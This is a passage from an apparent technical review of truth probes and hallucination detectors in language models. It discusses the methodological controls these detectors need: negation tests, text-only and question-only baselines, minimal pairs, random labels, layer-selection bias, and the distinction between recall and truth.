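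Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test Azaria and Mitchell's method. They rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B, trained it on plain statements about every topic except scientific facts, and tested it on that topic. Its accuracy was 81% to 83% on plain statements, depending on the layer, and 37% to 41% on negated ones. When they held out companies instead, it was 72% to 77% on plain statements and 43% to 56% on negated ones.

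A probe that tracked truth should have stayed near 82% on the negated facts, and one that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%. The actual scores were in between, so the probes had probably learned a mixture of the two.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. But the training data also contained about 16,000 plain statements, so the negated ones made up roughly 3% of the total and had little influence on the probe.

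Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by a second dimension. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

hidden state ≈ average + τ t_G + τp t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is one that reverses with "not". For plain statements, true and false separate along t_G + t_P, and for negated statements along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum, and if t_P is the longer of the two, it ranks negated statements backwards.

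The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. So t_P could simply reflect whether the model associates the two names in the sentence.

As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it, the method finds a truth direction by least-squares regression on the true-false labels, and a second direction that separates plain from negated statements. The training data must include both plain and negated statements for the method to find both directions. It then fits a logistic regression to the statements' positions along the two directions. The method was 94% accurate on simple statements. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

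Vicidomini found the same reversal in another model family. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction derived from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction (t_G) scored 0.954. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction (t_P) are perpendicular, that cosine implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

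The pattern may vary between layers of a network. Poulis and colleagues note that Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. In Poulis and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of "not" changes with depth. A forum reader also asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features. According to the reply, posted with a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it might be, although the direction also worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and sentences ending in an exclamation mark.

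The early probes' failure doesn't show that the models lack a truth signal. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained new probes on negated statements. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes separated true from false about as well as probes for plain statements did.

### How much the wording gives away

Some datasets reveal their labels through the choice of words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that has the text but no language model. The classifier counts words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of letters, and trains on the same statements as the probe. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

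share recovered = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor was close to 50% accuracy, including 46% for cities and 53% for a large set of miscellaneous facts. The exceptions were "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where it reached 99% and 97%. A classifier can solve these by weighting each number word by the number's size and its position in the sentence, so a probe's high score on new number comparisons is not evidence of a truth signal.

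Garg also calculated floors for transfer between datasets. This table gives accuracies, with the text-only classifier trained and tested on the same datasets as the probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
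| Plain cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probes recover (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the available distance. Wording can't explain the first two results.

The last row is less favourable, because the 13B model's probe got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong. A classifier that had learned which number words go with "true" in "larger than" statements would get all of them wrong, so the probe may have learned much the same thing. This could also explain why Marks and Tegmark saw opposite directions for these two datasets in the 13B model.

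The floor in the third row is 35% because the negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the plain one with the label reversed, so a classifier that memorises the pairs does worse than chance. Garg doesn't calculate a recovered share when the floor is this far below chance, because the clues in the text then point to the wrong label and the floor no longer measures how much the text reveals about it.

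Garg ran the same check on other published probes, and some did much worse. Probes that infer a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a chat model's hidden states were 94% to 98% accurate, but word counts alone gave 92% to 98%. The researchers had generated those conversations by having models play users with each attribute, so the attribute was present in the text.

A text-only floor may understate how well text alone can separate true statements from false ones, since a better text classifier might score higher. It also leaves out clues that depend on knowledge from pretraining. A classifier based on word counts does no better than guessing on the city statements, yet the probability that a language model assigns to those statements closely tracks their truth. A probe that beats the floor could therefore still be detecting probable text, so this control doesn't replace the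 negation control.

### How much the question gives away

Some detectors predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be right. They can do well just by recognising hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so a detector can predict the outcome from the subject. Questions with two options are easier to guess. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If a key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as wrong, and a detector can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

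To measure the total effect, a classifier was trained to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer each question correctly. Its input was the output of a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which was given the question, and it had no access to Llama's hidden states. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

They then removed the shortcuts they could identify, by excluding two-option questions or by testing on subjects that were absent from the training data. These are the AUROCs before and after:

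| Dataset | Change | Question only | Probe on Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.68 or 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 |
| Mintaka | Both | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Explain | New subjects | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 |

The study's tables give two starting values for HotpotQA. One is identical to the figure for another dataset and may be a copying error.

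Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the probe's and attribute the difference to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On ParaRel, the difference grew from 6 to 13 points when they tested on new subjects, and they suggest that removing shortcuts makes probes rely more on the model's knowledge. But points are harder to gain near a perfect score. By Garg's formula, the probe closed 35% of the gap between the question-only score and a perfect score on the original test and 30% on new subjects, so there is no clear increase. On Explain, which asks for long answers, the share fell from 50% to 17%.

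The subtraction may also remove too much. Obscure questions are harder for any model, and a text encoder may recognise some of them. The subtraction would then discard the hidden state's information about how obscure a question is, even if the hidden state carries that information because the model has learned little about the subject.

After the changes, the model's output was often as informative as its hidden states. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, and the probabilities of its most likely first tokens gave an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel, 0.74 on HotpotQA and 0.76 on Mintaka, at least as high as the probe's. The probe did clearly better only on Explain.

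### Pooling easy and hard tasks

The way builders combine a benchmark's data can also reveal its labels. RAGTruth contains model responses to three tasks: answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. People marked which responses contained claims the source text doesn't support. Researchers often report one score for all three tasks.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, one of the leading detectors on this benchmark, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP combines measurements of how much certain attention heads attend to the source text and how much the feed-forward blocks change the hidden state. On Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.73 overall, but within single tasks it was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for structured data.

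The overall score is higher than all three because the tasks have very different error rates. The published results imply that the test set has 150 responses per task, of which these contain errors:

- structured data: 123
- questions: 52
- summaries: 51

A rule that flags every response to a structured-data task, without looking at the response itself, catches 123 of the 226 responses with errors (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 without (12%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two rates, which is 0.71 here. This matches the figure Dubanowska and colleagues report for the same rule. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.70, and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.71.

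A detector can easily follow this rule by accident. Prompts with structured data are in JSON, a format full of braces and field names, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly.

The hidden states may still contain some information about errors. Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes that scored 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks. But these modest scores didn't carry over to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where ReDeEP scored 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.55.

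The linear probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD, but that figure is harder to interpret. In several of the study's results, the probes' AUROC equals their average accuracy over the two classes, which suggests that it was calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of continuous scores. An AUROC calculated this way would fall to about 0.5 if the scores all shifted on SQuAD, even if the ranking was still good.

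The RAGTruth probes in *Grounding Probes* still worked well on question answering in HaluEval, so Dubanowska and colleagues' conclusion that generalisation to new data is currently out of reach is too strong as a general claim. But a high overall score on a mixed benchmark is poor evidence of a signature unless the score also holds within each task.

### Unfamiliar phrasing

Most test statements are short, clean sentences like those that fill a model's training data. Haller and colleagues tested whether truth can still be read from a model's internal states when the same facts appear in less familiar forms. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version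 was.

A new probe was trained on each altered dataset, so a drop in AUROC can't result from strange sentences appearing only in the test data. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at an AUROC of 0.96 or higher and got steadily worse as perplexity rose. The other models showed the same trend, which was almost flat in Gemma-3-4B and steepest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model.

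Exact slopes are hard to compare across the study's analyses. For the same model, kind of probe and MMLU exam questions, one analysis gives a slope of −1.76 and another gives −0.53.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the fall in the probe's AUROC. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions the model answered correctly, AUROC was higher but fell at a similar rate. Translating statements into French and Spanish also lowered AUROC without raising perplexity, so perplexity explains only part of what makes a statement harder for a probe to classify.

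Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to their training data. But some of the changes they made to the statements also remove information. A typo in a city's name can make it hard to tell which city is meant, and a machine translation can be wrong. When the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true, its answers got worse at least as fast as the probes did. The probes may therefore have got worse because the model had trouble understanding the sentences, rather than because it relies on familiar wording.

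An AUROC measured on clean sentences is weak evidence of performance on messy ones. Two studies of the same model could get different results because one used tidier text.

### Minimal pairs, random labels and untrained networks

A minimal pair is two statements that differ in one word or name, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subject, length and sentence structure are the same in both, so they can't predict which one is true. Vicidomini changes a content word instead of adding "not", because adding "not" would introduce the direction that reverses under negation.

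If the changed word comes last, a probe trained on the hidden state there may still learn only that "star" goes with true and "planet" with false. Vicidomini therefore ends every statement with a full stop and uses the hidden state there. Before the first layer, the full stop has the same vector in both statements, so the AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models before any layer had processed the sentence.

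The full stop also affected how many dimensions truth appeared to take up. With it, a full linear probe beat a single direction by 0.094 on average, which suggested more than one dimension. Without it, the difference shrank to 0.016, and truth would have looked one-dimensional in nearly every model only because the hidden state contained the answer word.

Both statements in a minimal pair should go into the same split, training or test. Otherwise, a probe can learn about a test statement from its partner in the training set. Minimal pairs don't control for text probability, since the true version is usually the more likely text.

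A random-label test checks the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. The researcher randomly swaps "true" and "false" within each pair, repeats every step and records the final AUROC. Vicidomini did this 200 times with 45 pairs and 29 sets of hidden states from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the runs. With the real labels it was 0.938, which no random run reached. The estimated chance of an AUROC at least that high with random labels is therefore (0 + 1) / (200 + 1), or about 0.5%.

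A related check, the control task, tests whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work Garg cites, gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe that can memorise words will also succeed on new sentences. If a probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones may also come from memorisation. For statements about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and test the probe on other sentences about the same cities.

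The last of these controls replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. Its activations still carry information about the input words, and a probe can sometimes score well from that alone. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and statements about classes of animals. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and 1.0 with the trained weights.

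This shows that the probes couldn't have succeeded without pretraining, but it doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that pretraining produces a truth direction. A model with random weights also lacks everything else it would have learned, including which words often occur together, so a probe for probable text would fail this test too.

### The best of 33 layers

Researchers usually try a probe or statistic at every layer and report the best result. With a small test set, this can make noise look like a weak signature.

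If a score has nothing to do with truth, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false items. With 40 of each, this is √(81 / 19,200), or about 0.065. A model with 32 layers has 33 sets of hidden states, counting the one before the first layer. The highest of 33 independent results lies, on average, about 2.08 standard errors above the mean, and 0.5 + 2.08 × 0.065 is about 0.635. If the researcher also decides after the fact whether high or low scores mean "false", the average rises to about 0.65.

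Many of the untrained statistics have AUROCs in this range. The problem gets smaller with more data. With 4,000 true and 4,000 false items, the best of 33 useless layers would have an average AUROC of only 0.513.

Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers rank the items in nearly the same order and share many of the same chance successes. If all 33 rankings were identical, choosing among them would gain nothing and the average would stay at 0.5. Vicidomini's result with random labels falls in between. With 45 pairs, choosing among 29 independent layers would have given an average of about 0.62, but the actual average was 0.588, roughly what eight independent layers would give if we ignore the matching within pairs.

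Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the layer on a validation set and measuring the AUROC on a separate test set. Luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test set, so a useless signature again averages 0.5, however many layers they tried. This also works for choices of token, probe type and sign, as long as researchers make them all before using the test set. When data are scarce, cross-validation can serve the same purpose if researchers choose the layer in each round using only the training portion.

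### A checklist

These steps start with the checks that take the least work. The example is a probe on LLaMA-2-13B that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons. It then classified statements about Spanish words with 97% accuracy.

1. State what "false" means, and keep related items together when splitting the data. Here, "false" means factually wrong statements that the researchers supplied. The training and test statements share no facts.

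2. Choose the layer, token and sign without the test set. Marks and Tegmark chose the layer by swapping hidden states in prompts about cities, and the number statements fixed the sign.

3. Compare the score with chance for a test set of that size. There are 354 Spanish statements, so the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The probe is more than 17 standard errors above 50%.

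4. See how well a classifier does with only the text, the question or the type of task. Garg's text classifier scored 49%. All the Spanish statements follow one template and half are true, so there are no easier and harder groups to exploit.

5. Check whether probable text would explain the result. This is the weak point, because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset. The 97% alone can't tell a truth probe from one that detects probable text.

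6. Test the probe on data where the suspected clue points the other way. For negated Spanish statements, the correlation is −0.89. A probe trained on plain and negated cities still had 96% accuracy on them, so that probe can't be relying on probability. It is a different probe from the one in this example, however, and its success doesn't settle what the number-trained probe detects.

7. Repeat the procedure with random labels and with an untrained network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* ran the second check for a different model and topic, which makes it likely, but not certain, that this probe also depends on pretraining.

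8. Change the phrasing, then the model. The same recipe gave 97% on LLaMA-2-70B, which extends the result to a larger model but not to another family. Haller and colleagues' results suggest that the score would fall if the statements contained typos.

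## Errors the models make themselves: truth, recall or a property of the text

A model's own errors often contradict nothing it has learned, as in the example of Adam Kalai's birthday, so a probe that works on supplied statements could fail on these errors. Suppose a model has learned the right answer to 80% of the questions in a test. About 80% of supplied false statements then contradict something it has learned. But if the model writes its own answers and always gives the most probable one, most of its errors come from the other 20% of questions.

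### Plausible falsehoods and the models' own answers

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*) first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on the same two models and matched its best average accuracies to within 0.2 percentage points.

Servedio and colleagues then made the false statements harder to detect. Azaria and Mitchell had filled their templates with random wrong answers, which gave sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues instead had each model score all the available wrong answers, and sampled from those that gave a sentence with perplexity at most 10% above that of the true one. They kept a fact only if the true answer ranked in the top tenth of the candidates, as a rough sign that the model had learned it.

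Probes trained on the original statements averaged 74% accuracy on the new ones for Llama and 65% for OPT, compared with 83% and 72% on the original versions of the same five topics. The new false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so a probe that detected only probable text could not have reached these accuracies.

Probes did much worse on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times, graded the answers with GPT-4o mini, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested them on answers to questions from another. Average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

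The probes were trained as well as tested on the models' own answers, so refitting failed here, not just transfer. Much of the failure is probably due to the choice of questions. Each had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe couldn't do better by judging from the question alone. Li and colleagues' comparison didn't remove that shortcut, which may be why the same kind of probe did better there.

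But the choice of questions makes the test unusually hard. When a model alternates between a right and a wrong answer, random sampling may decide which one appears, and the hidden states may contain nothing that favours either. The test also leaves out errors that a model makes every time.

### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the answer is true. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata facts and divided the models' errors into two kinds.

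An unassociated error has little to do with the subject. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about a person of that name might answer "Portland". Attention carries little useful information from the name to the end of the prompt, so the model produces a city that would be plausible for almost anyone.

In an associated error, the wrong answer has a real link to the subject. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model might answer "Chicago". It recalls information about Obama and extracts a city from it, just as it would to produce the correct answer, "Honolulu". It can produce "Chicago" instead because that city appears with Obama so often in the training text. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.

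Cheang and colleagues told the two kinds of error apart by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose Chicago, Honolulu and Portland are the only possible answers, and each has a probability of 1/3 without the name. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with Obama's name, the divergence is 0.17 bits. If they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 with Brenda Johnston's name, it is 0.003 bits. The researchers classified an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

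The table shows how well five detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers (AUROC). The first three are trained probes.

| Detector's input | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
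| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The scores near 0.5 for Llama come from the two measures that don't use internal states. The probes scored 0.58 to 0.69. With 200 correct answers and 200 errors in each test, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.03, so 0.69 is well above chance. That probe also used the last layer, which is often not the best one for reading truth. The results support the claim that internal states *mainly* reflect recall, but the states also seem to carry some information about correctness.

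Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups. They selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject's name, so a detector based on attention to that name was bound to perform poorly. They acknowledge this and report a separate test, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token. This changed the predictions for associated errors about as much as for correct answers, and had much less effect on unassociated errors. The selection may also favour confident errors, because a confident prediction can change more when the name is blocked. That would help explain why the answer's probability was no use as a detector.

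Cheang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new prompts, the trained model refused 82% of those that had originally led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. The second rate is close to the 29.5% for prompts that Llama had originally answered correctly.

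An average over all errors would hide this weakness. If a single probe matched Llama's best scores on both kinds, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's responses about the least-viewed subjects and 14% about the most-viewed, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Associated errors were therefore 29% of all errors about the most-viewed subjects. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so a detector could do worse in use than on a benchmark full of obscure subjects.

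### When a pattern supplies the answer

A model can also answer confidently about someone it has never encountered, if the question fits a pattern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They created patterns by having a person's surname determine an attribute with probability ρ and choosing the attribute at random otherwise.

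Wang and colleagues then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training data and of new people, whom they created by changing middle names. Any answer about a new person counted as a hallucination. They tested detectors including perplexity, entropy, an attention score and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose. The same thing happened when they added the biographies to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

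At ρ = 0, the model can be confident only about people it has memorised, so its confidence distinguishes them from new people. At ρ = 0.9, the surname alone justifies about 90% confidence in a city, so the model can be confident without recalling the person. The experiment therefore tests whether detectors can tell memory from a good guess. It can't show whether they detect falsehood, because the new people have no real birthplaces.

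Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a simpler learning method. They consider a region where the label is +1 for 99% of examples and −1 for the rest, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Given enough data, a model that generalises well gives outputs close to 0.98 for new examples in that region, including those whose label is −1. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore miss these errors.

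To look for the effect in large models, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how strongly a question and the model's answer are associated by the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention them:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery. The wrong answer's overlap with "computer scientist" is 0.0785, about eight times the right answer's 0.0099. Both answers' overlaps with Adve's name are below 0.001.

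Wang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by overlap and tested detectors on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every detector got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave more consistent answers and reported higher confidence when overlap was higher. This part of the study is correlational, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, such as subject or difficulty. But its results agree with the artificial experiment, where only ρ changed.

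### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

If internal states mainly reflect a model's confidence in an answer, training it to predict its own errors should teach it to measure that confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option. To produce these predictions, they trained a linear probe and small additions to the model's weights.

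On topics left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy. The untrained models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04. The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options / log of the number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.24 bits out of a maximum of 2, so the consistency is 0.88. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it's wrong, but the consistency is the same in both cases.

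For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

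The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic test problems fell between the training problems in difficulty, while the science and medicine tests covered new topics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had apparently learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which didn't help them on other kinds.

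Predictions from a probe also followed consistency in the middle of the network, not just at the last layer, where consistency might have been easy to learn because that layer determines the model's answer probabilities. The middle-layer predictions tracked accuracy much less. If ordinary correctness probes use the same signal, they could transfer between datasets and still miss an error that the model makes every time.

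Consistency is also a limited guide to correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared how often a model repeats its answer with whether its most common answer is right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve tests but never exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average consistency but the lowest correlation, at 0.20.

### A second model as the reader

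If a signature reflects information a model has about its own errors, it should be strongest in the model that made them. Several studies have instead trained probes on an observer, a second model that is given the finished text.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave Gemma-2 models a news article followed by a sentence that the article either did or didn't support. A linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop detected the unsupported sentences with an F1 score of 0.97 to 0.99. F1 combines the share of unsupported sentences caught with the share of flagged sentences that were in fact unsupported. GPT-4.1 models had written both kinds of sentence on request, so the probe may have learned some regularity in how those models invent details.

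The study's second test used short stories whose endings could contradict an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The F1 score was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. If half the endings are contradictory, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so the smaller observer's result is modest.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text. The passages it scored as least like hallucinations consistently contained repetition, such as quoted posts and formulaic phrases. The probe may therefore be measuring, at least in part, whether a text repeats what came before. That is useful for checking a summary but has little to do with whether a claim is true.

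*Grounding Probes* used human-labelled responses from RAGTruth, written by six models including GPT-4. Its four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Leaving one of the writing models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Some of the score came from pooling tasks with different error rates, since the best observer's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.859 when it was calculated separately for each of the three tasks and then averaged.

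*External Observers May See More Clearly* used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to find the token where an unsupported passage begins in answers written by Mistral-7B. The researchers compared it with probes on Mistral's own activations, using the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing would score 0.005. The best score was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral. SmolLM2 scored higher with three of the five classifier designs, but the test contained only 57 such tokens and used one random seed, so the two are best regarded as similar.

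An observer can't access the writer's hidden states, so its success must come from the text, the evidence supplied with it, and what the observer has learned, rather than from the writer's self-knowledge. The same is true of most experiments in which a model reads supplied statements, because the model didn't write them.

This doesn't show that models lack information about their own errors. On RAGTruth and the news articles, the observer can read the source passage and check the claims against it. When a model answers from memory, it has no passage to compare, and O'Neill and colleagues did not test claims about outside facts. A result in *Grounding Probes* hints that checking claims against a source differs from judging them from memory. Probes trained to recognise correct answers without a source scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, although they also differed from the main probes in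 other ways, including the number of dimensions.

A direct comparison would have two models answer questions from memory, then test a probe on each model's hidden states as it processes both sets of answers. If a model's hidden states carry information about its own mistakes that the other model's states lack, its probe should detect those mistakes better than the other model's probe, even on facts that neither model has learned.

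### When probes beat the stated answer

One reply to the recall argument is that probes are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. This would be surprising if hidden states showed only how firmly a model holds an answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with model outputs on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using three datasets with two possible answers per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

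| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, stated | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, stated | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in every comparison. Except on CREAK, however, the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong in only a small share of cases. Most disagreements occurred when at least one of the two had low confidence. The probes' confidence also matched their accuracy better, which Liu and colleagues consider the main reason for their advantage.

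The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of data, its stated answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of the large gap on CREAK before fine-tuning may therefore have arisen because the model hadn't learned the task.

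*Grounding Probes* found a larger difference in newer models. The researchers asked each observer whether the response contained anything the source didn't support, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They used a single untuned prompt, and the AUROC below 0.5 came from Llama 3.1 8B, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap. So a model's answer can leave out information in its hidden states, but here that information is about how a text relates to its source.

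When models answer from memory, some probes still distinguish right answers from wrong ones where confidence doesn't help. This is the best evidence against the view that probes detect only recall. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, and Huang and colleagues' probe scored about 0.80 on confident errors from Mistral-7B. But both tests used different questions for the right and wrong answers, so the probes could have learned which kinds of question tend to mislead the model. Servedio and colleagues ruled this out by comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions, and their probes did little better than chance.

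## Editing activations and carrying directions between models

A probe can detect truth in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information to answer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only the second to choose an answer. A probe on the first number has an AUROC of 1, but setting that number to zero leaves every answer unchanged.

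To find out whether a model uses a signature, researchers edit the hidden states while the model runs. For a direction u of length 1, the usual edits are:

- removing the direction: h becomes h − (u · h)u
- adding it, also called steering: h becomes h + au, where a sets the strength
- swapping: h is replaced by the hidden state from another prompt

(DoLa is an intervention too, but it changes the scores of candidate words and leaves the hidden states alone.)

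Adding a direction tests whether it can change the model's answer, while removing it tests whether the model gives the same answer without it. These results can differ. Suppose a model represents truth with two numbers, both −1 for a false statement, and later layers answer "true" if their sum is positive. Adding 3 to the first number changes the sum from −2 to 1, which flips the answer. Removing the first number only changes the sum to −1, so the answer stays "false". Swapping shows where in the network the relevant information is, but it also replaces everything else in the hidden state.

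Any large enough edit will disrupt a model, so these experiments also need a control, such as an equally disruptive edit along a random direction.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward block. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the block's output. Gao and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to a token as

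contribution = length of the neuron's vector / length of the block's total output

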